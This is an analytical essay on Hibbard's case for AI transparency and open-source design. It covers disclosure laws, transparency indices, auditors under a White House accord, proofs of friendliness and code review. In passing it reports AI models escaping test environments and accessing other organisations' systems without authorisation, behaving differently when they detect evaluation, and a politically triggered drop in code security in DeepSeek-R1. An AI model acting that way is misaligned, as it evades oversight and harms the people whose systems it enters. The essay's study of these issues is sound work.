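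Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes a middle course in which outside investigators publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators are not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. They could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which partly addresses the worry about capture. Cotra had helped write a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, on an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That report explained its methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

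Hibbard's best example of hidden wrongdoing also shows that outsiders can uncover it without seeing the code. Hibbard (2019), in *We Need AI Transparency*, an opinion piece he submitted to the *New York Times*, cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen, a respectable company, had secretly programmed diesel cars to recognise an official test and to run cleanly only then. Open code might have prevented this, but the researchers whose measurements led to the exposure did not need it. They drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured the exhaust.

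AI is harder to catch in this way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has worked with OpenAI on how a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. An inspector who sees only a model's answers may see only how it behaves under test, like someone watching a Volkswagen on a test bench. That is a reason to let inspectors see training records and the model's internal reasoning, which they could not get from the source code.

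### Seeing without the power to dismiss

Even if the builders published everything, the public would still need some way to act on what it read. Lawmakers and chief executives care what voters and shareholders know in large part because those groups can dismiss them. The public cannot dismiss the head of an AI company. If he does not care what people think, and no law stops him, transparency will only let them see more clearly what he is doing.

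Having to disclose a conflict of interest can make people behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was higher. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they could keep it secret, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The guessers could not punish or replace an adviser, and the public is in roughly the same position with AI companies.

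Economists have found that transparency can cause problems even when the principal has power over the agent. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) models an agent who wants to look competent and knows that the principal sees every action. The agent does what a competent agent would be likely to do and ignores private information that points the other way. The principal may then do better to watch only the results. This is reasonable advice about fund managers but less useful for AI, where a bad result might be a catastrophe.

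OpenAI voluntarily accepted something very like Hibbard's sixth step. Its 2018 charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A nonprofit board controlled the company, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had formal authority but could not use it without destroying the company. More transparency might have helped the board to act sooner or to explain itself better.

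Hibbard wanted regulation and a public movement as well as disclosure, which he did not expect to be enough alone. Publicity can help people who hold other powers, such as employees who can resign, customers who can leave and legislators who can pass laws. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions an outside report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. The report alarmed people in the field, some of whom were calling for new regulation. They could not dismiss anyone at Anthropic, but they could take the information to legislators.

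Transparency is therefore most useful to people who can also impose sanctions, and the 2008 paper does not provide a way to do so. It proposes that the law recognise builders as humanity's agents but does not specify who could sue them, or for what. Under guardianship, by contrast, a court can remove a guardian whom the orphan has no power to dismiss.

### Whether openness reassures the public

Hibbard's second argument for transparency is that open source design would encourage cooperation in the politics of AI. He expected the general debate on AI to be even more strenuous than the academic one, and thought it should be, given the stakes. But he argued that openness would reassure people that they, and experts they trust, have a part in the decisions.

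Hibbard's evidence came from his own software. He had feared publishing the source code of Vis5D, his data visualisation program, but his fears never came true, and other people's generosity kept surprising him. The mailing lists for Vis5D and two later systems had some foolishness but never a flame war. By contrast, the community around a proprietary system in his university department was full of mistrust and technical problems. Hibbard called this evidence anecdotal, but it was strong enough to reshape his general political attitudes. The people on his mailing lists all wanted a good way to turn data into pictures and did not expect to lose their livelihoods if it worked, whereas machines that can do every job give people much more to quarrel about.

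Experiments on trust give the argument only limited support. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Gregory Porumbescu and colleagues compared the Netherlands and South Korea in two similar series of experiments. Transparency had a weak effect on trust in both countries and sometimes reduced it, especially in South Korea.

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is closer to the case of AI. Students on an online course graded each other's work, and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how it worked. Giving them still more detail removed this benefit. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally however much they were told.

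This partly supports Hibbard, who thought people would be reassured by taking part in the process rather than by liking every outcome. But complete source code is about as much detail as anyone could supply, and reading it does not give people a part in any decision.

AI companies now make the reassurance argument themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, six of them signed a voluntary safety accord at a White House meeting in September 2026, where Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Basu quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that "safety is how trust is earned".

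Companies' recent disclosures were hardly reassuring. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after they reached the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Experts whom everyone trusts have also been hard to find. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI safety.

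Hibbard's two arguments are also somewhat in tension. If builders are hiding corruption, disclosure that works will expose it and rightly anger the public, so a rise in trust is a poor test of whether disclosure is working.

### From source code to surveillance and persuasion

Hibbard kept writing about transparency after 2008, but he paid more and more attention to what organisations do with AI. *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (Hibbard, 2015) does not mention source code. In it, he argued that AI already existed in the networks of companies that knew what people searched for, what they bought and who their friends were. It would not arrive as a box that answers questions, like IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Organisations used these networks to target advertisements, set prices, win elections and detect fraud. The systems found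 patterns among millions of people that were too large for any human mind to notice, so the people concerned were only dimly aware of them. Competition gave the organisations a motive to keep the work secret.

In 2015 he conceded that companies had valid reasons for secrecy, and pointed out that Google was hosting his essay for free. He asked only for the right balance between the companies' interests and the public's.

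By 2019 Hibbard no longer wanted a balance. In *We Need AI Transparency* he warned that billions of devices with artificial eyes, ears and voices were giving whoever controlled the servers surveillance power that would become absolute. He thought China had already passed the tipping point. National governments were trying to keep foreign AI servers away from their citizens, but he thought citizens also needed protection from domestic ones. In his earlier papers he had wanted regulators to prescribe what machines value. Now he thought the possible uses of AI would be too complex and change too fast for regulation to anticipate, and that the only hope for democracy was "complete transparency about how AI works and what it is being used for". He allowed that national security might need an exception, but not for any system that interacts with the public.

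The 2023 essay, which the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* both rejected, focuses on persuasion. Machines had by then equalled human skill with language, and Hibbard observed that much of the most advanced research was done at advertising companies, which use AI primarily to persuade people. A system in intimate conversation with much of the population would learn how to persuade each person individually and how to create peer pressure among them. He proposed that any AI system that communicates with the public over the internet should be totally transparent or lose its access. Democracies could enforce this within their own territory, as China already restricts content it dislikes. Developers would have to publish source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions that owners and operators give to their systems.

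Hibbard therefore returned to calling for transparency about source code, and added transparency about how AI is used. This closes much of the gap at step 7, because an owner's instructions to a system are the kind of decision that principals need to know about. The internet rule also gives the public a sanction it lacked in 2008, since the public can take away a builder's audience even though it cannot dismiss him.

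The proposal still has gaps. Hibbard's list does not name the trained parameters, which determine most of what a language model does. The rule would also be much easier to enforce against a company that offers a chatbot under its own name than against someone whose system posts under human names. In 2019 Hibbard had argued that AI systems must interact with the world to control people and so will reveal their presence, but a covert persuader would take care to hide its presence.

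### How much the companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the public can find out about 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. It is the third edition of an index that began in 2023. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its distribution and use. Developers earn points for disclosing information, whether or not it is flattering. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, with some help from AI agents.

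The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The comparison is inexact because the 2025 edition has new indicators and includes companies earlier editions left out. But companies that had taken part before also did worse, with Meta losing 29 points and OpenAI 14. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

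Several indicators match items on Hibbard's 2023 list, including whether a developer releases code that lets others train and run the model, whether it discloses the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives to a chatbot), and what its largest government contracts and main business customers are. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use the models, and the effects on the economy. They usually published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

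The scores also matter for the step from transparency to open source, because they show that a company can give its model away and still say little about its own decisions. Many developers now release open weights, meaning a trained model's numerical parameters, often without the training data or the full training code. Wan and colleagues found that developers with open flagship models tended to be more transparent than the rest, but two companies accounted for the difference. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, whereas DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Anyone can download a model from these three, but the public knows little about how they made it or who uses it and for what. Hibbard asked for more than open weights, so the scores are not evidence about a fully open project.

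### What the law makes them disclose

Two laws now require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act covers companies of any size that offer general-purpose models in Europe.

| Who learns something | California | European Union |
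|---|---|---|
| The public | The developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks; with each new model, its intended uses, a summary of the risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators | A summary of the content used for training |
| The authorities | Critical safety incidents; regular summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally | On request, technical documents on design, training and testing; for the most powerful models, serious incidents |
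| Companies that build on the model | Only what the public sees | Documents on what the model can do and where it fails |
| Anyone who sees source code | Nobody | The European Commission, if it requests access for an evaluation |

The public learns more in California than in Europe, and what it learns is closer to Hibbard's definition of transparency, since a risk plan commits managers to decisions that outsiders can hold them to. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe what they have removed and keep the full text for five years. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as a misleading statement about its risks. Hibbard's first argument lacks this kind of sanction, though $1 million is not much to a company like OpenAI, which, Basu reported, was seeking funds at a valuation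 of about $1.4 trillion.

European officials can see much more than Californian ones, but they have to keep it confidential. The European law also exempts some open-source developers from preparing technical documents for authorities and other companies. To qualify, a developer must release its model under a free licence and publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use, and the model must not be among the most powerful. The legislators thus accepted open release as a substitute for some kinds of disclosure, much as Hibbard did at step 7, though the scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba suggest that it is a poor substitute.

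### Auditors under the White House accord

The US federal government has preferred voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of oversight: each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

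According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Under these four layers, the auditor sees what the company shows him, and his reports go to the directors but not to the public or the government. Hibbard rejected this arrangement in 2023, and his worry about capture applies fully here because each company hires its own auditor.

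Some companies have let outsiders publish more than this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make everything public itself because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. The public shares the interest in keeping information from malicious actors, but the commercial reason for secrecy protects the company, and by Hibbard's argument principals should distrust reasons of that sort.

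OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The announcement lists source code and training data among the things assessors may see if their work requires it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These assessors may therefore see some of the material that Hibbard wanted to make public.

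Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

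Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one assessment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It also sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

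The restriction on internal models is serious because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and the public will learn nothing from this assessment about how such a model behaves. Mowshowitz also quotes a different restriction on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

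Even an auditor who could see and publish everything would have trouble deciding whether a company had passed. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. In 2003, Yudkowsky had raised much the same objection to government inspectors. Cotra proposes that outside investigators should for now work more like scientists than auditors, looking for and publishing new evidence about the risks that companies and governments can use to develop standards.

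## Open designs and the search for errors

Transparency might catch a dishonest builder, but an honest one can also build a dangerous machine by mistake. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that publishing the design is the best protection against such mistakes, whether or not the design can be proved safe. If nobody can prove that an AI will stay friendly to people as it develops, the next best safeguard is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws, which an open source design allows. If someone does prove this, the proof may contain an error, and open publication is the best way to find it. Many readers could also check that the design meets the conditions the proof assumes. Jamais Cascio had made a similar argument in 2007.

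Since this covers both cases, Hibbard did not need to show that a proof is impossible. He tried anyway, drawing on a September 2006 dispute between Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

### What Legg proved

Yudkowsky wanted to design an AI and prove that it would remain friendly however often it rewrote itself. Legg replied in a blog post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI", where he argued that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. According to the blogger Artir (2016), in *on the possible futility of friendly ai research*, Legg's sketch of a proof was not solid. But Legg published a related, sound theorem in the same year as his post.

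Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if, after some finite number of mistakes, it is always right. The complexity of a sequence or a program is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Call a predictor "n-strong" if it can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n. For every n such predictors exist, but once n is large enough, nobody can prove of any particular predictor that it is n-strong. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

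1. For any predictor, there is a sequence that defeats it. Run the predictor, and at each step write down the opposite of what it predicts.
2. A program that writes this sequence needs only the predictor and a few more instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.
3. An n-strong predictor can learn everything up to complexity n, so the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least about n.
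4. Now suppose that some fixed set of true axioms could prove, for a huge n, that a particular predictor is n-strong. A simple program could go through all possible proofs in order and print the first predictor that any of them certifies.
5. That program has to contain the axioms and the number n, but writing down n takes only about log n digits. So the program is much shorter than n, and yet it produces a predictor whose complexity is at least about n. This is a contradiction, so there is no such proof.

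The theorem concerns n-strong predictors, which must master every sequence up to a given complexity, including those built to defeat weaker programs. A machine could outdo people at physics and politics without coming close to this standard. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about a powerful program's other properties. For many predictors, for example, it is trivial to prove that they never print a 7.

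### Intentions and achievements

By Hibbard's account, Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to prove only that an AI would keep its friendly intentions, not what it could achieve in the physical world. His essay *Ghosts in the Machine* helps explain why he thought these were separate matters. Many people had told him that an AI able to change its own code would delete any constraints. Yudkowsky asked where that decision would come from, since the AI has no self outside its program that could resent the program. If the program computes friendly decisions, then that program is the AI, so a proof about the AI's intentions would be a proof about how the program chooses.

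Programmers can sometimes prove such things. They might prove that a chess program only makes legal moves and always picks the move it rates highest, although nobody can prove that it will beat Magnus Carlsen. A commenter on Artir's post similarly suggested assuming that the AI is powerful and proving that, if so, it is safe. Legg's theorem does not rule out a proof of that form.

Hibbard thought that the distinction between an AI's intentions and its achievements does not hold. He argued that intentions must be implemented in the physical world, so proving a constraint on them requires proving that the AI can achieve a constraint on their physical implementation. Without a proof that an AI will achieve a constraint on the physical world, nobody can prove that it will maintain one on its intentions.

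This step is not valid. Legg's arguments concern success at difficult tasks, whereas Yudkowsky's proof assumes only that the computer keeps running its program correctly. Both are constraints on the physical world, but it may be possible to prove the second even if the first cannot be proved. Engineers usually assume that the computer runs correctly and prove the rest. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in *seL4* (2009), which reports a proof that the 8,700 lines of C code in the core of an operating system meet their specification, provided that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code work properly.

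Hibbard could have made a better argument from the same starting point. These assumptions are much less likely to hold for a super-intelligent machine than for an operating system, because the machine might redesign its own chips, and even very rare faults will occur over an indefinite future. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, noted that an AGI's safety would be especially hard to prove formally because nobody has a complete and consistent formal theory of the physical universe. A proof covers only a mathematical model of the machine. Physicists and engineers have to judge whether the real machine fits the model, and they can be confident without being certain.

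Proving that an AI has friendly intentions also requires showing that those intentions are about people. Someone might prove that a program will always maximise the quantity its code labels "human welfare", but the proof cannot show that the label refers to human welfare. If it actually refers to mannequins with happy faces, the program will always maximise those instead. Yudkowsky had raised this objection to Hibbard's own design, and it applies equally to attempts to prove that an AI is friendly.

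Designers could forbid a self-modifying machine to run any successor without a proof that it is as friendly as the current version, which would weaken the support that self-modification seems to give Hibbard. That support comes from the machine's need to build a successor with the same intentions, but a machine that failed to find a proof would stay as it was. Goertzel described a design of this general type, called GOLEM, in which the main program can change while the parts that evaluate goals and select new programs may be locked. He sketched an argument that such a system could become radically more intelligent and still keep its original goals. He expected locking those parts to make the system easier to prove things about but worse at learning.

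The known obstacle to proving that intentions last is serious, but it is logical rather than physical. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, considers a machine that will act only on what it can prove. To approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, the machine would have to prove that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this about itself. The machine can approve successors that use weaker rules, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. The paper offers only partial ways around this.

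### Later impossibility theorems

Other researchers have since tried to prove that no guarantee is possible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy considered an AI that is ordered to disobey. If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys, so it cannot be fully under control. This proves that no machine can carry out every possible order, but a machine could ignore the nonsensical ones and be perfectly safe, so the paradox is weak evidence against friendliness. Yampolskiy was arguing that control cannot be 100% certain, and allowed that a system of limited capability could be very beneficial at limited risk.

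Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a more careful result in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Any algorithm for checking whether highly expressive AGIs are safe must sometimes be wrong, leave some cases undecided or take impractically long. The paper uses Rice's theorem, among other tools. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Fox (2024) argues that the theorem is less useful here than others had thought, and that it cannot in general settle whether people could decide if an arbitrary machine is, for example, moral or contained.

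Even if Gumbau Mezquita is right, developers can accept some undecided cases. An inspector who rejects every bridge whose strength he cannot calculate will reject some sound bridges, but those he approves will stand. Yudkowsky did not need a method that works for all programs, because he meant to write one program with the proof in mind.

A proof of friendliness may still be possible, but nobody has produced one in the eighteen years since Hibbard's paper, so people have had to rely on his second-best safeguard.

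### Proofs that need checking

Hibbard's claim about errors in proofs is easier to defend. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, an essay on the Singularity Institute's strategy, also warns that a friendliness proof "may simply be wrong", and adds that any working AGI would end up far from its mathematical origins.

It is less clear that open publication is the best way to find the errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and Nicholas Katz found a serious gap within a few months, when only a handful of referees had the manuscript. Katz had agreed to check every line of his part, whereas nobody was responsible for checking Kempe's proof that way after it was published.

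Computers can now check the steps of a proof, so a proof needs fewer human readers than it did in 2008. But computers cannot tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted, or whether its assumptions hold. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems whose central protocols had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs in the specifications, the checking tools and the unproved code that linked each system to the rest of the computer, but none in the protocols. Hibbard thought a large community would carry out this kind of check on a proof's conditions, whereas here a team of four did it. The study supports openness because the team needed access to the code, but it does not show that the work required a large community.

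### Linus's law

Hibbard's faith in many readers comes close to Linus's law, though he never mentions it. Eric Raymond stated the law in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay about how Linus Torvalds and many volunteers wrote the operating system Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people examine the code, even a bug that baffles nearly all of them will be easy for someone.

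If each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, adding readers lowers the chance that everyone misses it. With N readers, that chance is 0.99<sup>N</sup>, or 37% for 100 readers and 5% for 300.

It depends, though, on people reading the code, having different blind spots, and recognizing a flaw when they see one. If nobody yet understands a certain kind of flaw, adding more readers won't help find it. Somebody also has to fix the flaw before it does serious damage. Raymond's volunteers found many bugs by running the software, seeing it fail, and trying again. That method works well for an operating system, but Yudkowsky feared an AI whose fault stays hidden until the machine is too powerful to correct.

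One experiment comes close to testing this arithmetic. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. The developers found 2.33 flaws on average, and nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. If every reviewer had a one-in-three chance of finding each flaw, ten independent reviewers would have nearly a 90% chance of finding all seven between them, while a single reviewer would have less than one chance in a thousand. This estimate is too optimistic because real flaws are not all equally hard to find, but the experiment supports Hibbard's preference for many minds. However, the researchers paid the reviewers and told them what to look for.

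### Open and closed software compared

Evidence from software in ordinary use is less favourable. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen compared published security flaws in 17 widely used open and closed programs, such as web browsers and operating systems. The flaws in the two groups did not differ significantly in severity. How well a producer repaired them depended on its own policy, not on whether its code was open. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the number of published flaws depends on both how many exist and how hard people have looked for them.

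In *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel as distributed by Red Hat. They report that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files with fewer contributors. This is better evidence against letting everyone edit a design than against letting everyone see it, because those developers were writing the code as well as reading it. Files that many people change are also probably more complicated, which could explain some of the difference.

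Security flaws in open source software can also last a long time. Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) that they survive for about four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium, which Google pays many people to develop as the basis of its browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic.

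A forum post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), had already remarked that even dedicated security software such as OpenSSL contained flaws that made the computers running it less safe. That year, OpenSSL released a version with the flaw later known as Heartbleed, which let strangers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Although anyone could read the code, hardly anyone did, and nobody reported the flaw until April 2014. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time worker.

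Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, in theory, openness may make no difference to security. Suppose attackers find new flaws at a rate of K/t, where t is the amount of testing the defenders have already done and K is a constant. Closing the code makes both the attackers' search and the defenders' testing less efficient by the same factor λ, so the rate becomes (K/λ)/(t/λ), which is still K/t. Anderson thought real systems would depart from this ideal in one direction or the other, for reasons that vary from case to case.

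Hibbard can take some comfort from this result. It assumes an attacker who benefits from reading the code as much as the defender does. When the danger is an accident, as it is in this part of his argument, no attacker is looking for the flaw, and the extra readers are all gain. (What other people might do with a published design is a separate worry.)

The studies support a weaker claim than Linus's law. Openness lets competent people look for errors, and they find more when more of them look, but publishing the code does not make anybody read it. An open AI project would need to recruit and pay reviewers, which Hibbard's paper does not mention. Automated systems could do some of the reviewing. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, such systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 18 real flaws as well as many that the organisers had planted.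 But a closed company can also run these systems on its own code, so they reduce the advantage of openness. Copies of one AI model are also likely to share blind spots, unlike a crowd of different people.

### What Vis5D can show

Hibbard rightly called his good experience with Vis5D users anecdotal evidence. It is better evidence about the users' manners than about errors in the software. He gave no bug counts for Vis5D or the proprietary system he compared it with, and two groups of users in the same field could differ for many reasons.

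Vis5D also met the conditions of Linus's law unusually well. Its users were scientists who knew roughly what pictures of their data should look like and needed them to be correct, and some of them could program. Someone would notice an error such as an upside-down storm, and the error would not kill anyone.

Hibbard's quarrel with Yudkowsky over machine motives is better evidence that publication exposes errors. Hibbard posted his rule about human happiness to a mailing list in May 2003, and within a day Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine might obey it by manufacturing mannequins. A private project whose members all shared Hibbard's view might never have heard the objection. But hearing it did not persuade Hibbard, who was still defending a version of the idea three years later. He did eventually correct himself in public on at least one point. His list of writings includes a 2012 note,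 *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, about his first publication on intelligent machines.

### When the behaviour is not in the code

All of this assumes that a competent reader can work out what the system will do from its source code. That was reasonable for handwritten rules, but a trained network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, so studying the code won't show whether the model lies.

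Hibbard might have anticipated this, because his design relied on a trained algorithm to recognise happiness. The source code would have contained only the instruction to maximise whatever this algorithm reported. The criteria for happiness would have been in the algorithm's learned parameters, and so would the fault that worried Yudkowsky. In January 2017 Hibbard noted a remark by Andrew Ng, then of the Chinese company Baidu, that data, not algorithms, keep competitors out. Ng was talking about business, but if the data are what matters, a company can publish its algorithms and give away very little.

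Goertzel, who ran an open source AGI project, came to a similar conclusion. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt had argued that closed code gives no better protection against bugs and design errors, and that open development brings in a wider range of people who can deal with surprises. By 2021 he thought it had become "more vividly clear" that open code was not enough. An AGI would learn from its experience, so if the running system used private data in an opaque way, publishing its code would do little to prevent central control or exploitation. His remedy was SingularityNET, a project to run AI on a network that many parties own and maintain. Decentralised ownership might prevent one company from controlling an AGI, but it does not help anyone find errors, and could make them harder to find, since investigators would have to piece together what happened on machines belonging to many owners.

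Hatta (2025), in *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI*, considers systems that can improve or copy themselves. Such a system might choose which data to collect, then alter them or create new training data without anyone checking. Outsiders would learn less and less about the current system from the original data, even if it were published. Hatta suggests that complete open source transparency may become essential because outside monitoring may not keep up. But he also expects AGIs to exchange data too fast for human oversight. If so, people would need other machines to read even a complete public record of the exchanges in time.

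### What an open AGI would have to publish

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. Copyleft is a licence condition that requires anyone who distributes a program to also supply its source code. Hatta points out that it works only because people can turn the source into the running program by a known procedure, so the code they read corresponds to the program they run. A trained model depends on the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the supporting software and the hardware. Even if a company publishes its code and weights, outsiders cannot confirm that the code produced the weights.

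He borrows his solution from the reproducible builds movement in free software, whose members make programs that anyone can rebuild from source and compare bit for bit with the official copy. A case from 2024 shows why such checks are useful. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and then hid a back door in it. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where reviewers would normally look. Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, discovered the back door after noticing that logging in to a computer took half a second too long. Because the program was open, he could take it apart to find the cause.

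Hatta lists seven requirements for an AGI. Five are engineering tasks of varying difficulty: listing every input, including the exact training data; making training repeatable; specifying the software and hardware; having independent bodies check the result; and keeping a signed log of every change the system makes to itself. The sixth is that the system must preserve these properties when it changes itself, so that each new version is as checkable as the last. Hatta admits that nobody knows how to ensure this, and the difficulty resembles the one Yudkowsky describes for successors. The seventh is that people can afford it.

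Existing standards require less. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative issued in October 2024, requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It does not require the data, which developers often have no right to redistribute. A substantially equivalent model might lack the flaw a reviewer is looking for, or have a different one.

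Different publications help with different errors:

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can look for | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programming mistakes and faults in the training method | What the model has learned |
| Weights | Bad behaviour, in tests of their own design, and its mechanism inside the model | Which training data caused it |
| Exact data, settings, software and hardware | Causes of bad behaviour, and any mismatch between the stated training and the weights | What the system has learned since release |
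| A log of the system's changes to itself | The change that introduced a fault | Whether the next change will be safe |
| Records of the live system and its data | Faults that appear only in use | How it would act in situations that have not arisen |

Training can be repeated exactly on a small scale. Hatta cites researchers who did so for seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial. Users had noticed that even finished language models sometimes give different answers to the same question when set to make no random choices. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to servers that process questions in batches of varying size, which changes the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. With a corrected method, one of the Qwen models, whose weights are public, gave identical output 1,000 times in a row. In a speed test on a smaller Qwen model, the first version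 of the correction made the server take about 61.5% longer, and another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

Hatta concedes that fully reproducing the largest models would cost too much for most developers at 2026 prices. He proposes starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild samples of the training of larger ones. Even a perfect rebuild proves only that a model came from the stated ingredients, not that it is safe. Reproduction helps the search for errors indirectly, because a researcher who can repeat the training can also leave out a suspicious batch of data and see whether the fault disappears.

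### A flaw in a model with public weights

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a fault in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked the model to write programs and checked them for security flaws. They found flaws in 19% of the programs when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and in 27.2% when they added that the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location had nothing to do with the task. When they described the customer as connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused to write the program 45% of the time.

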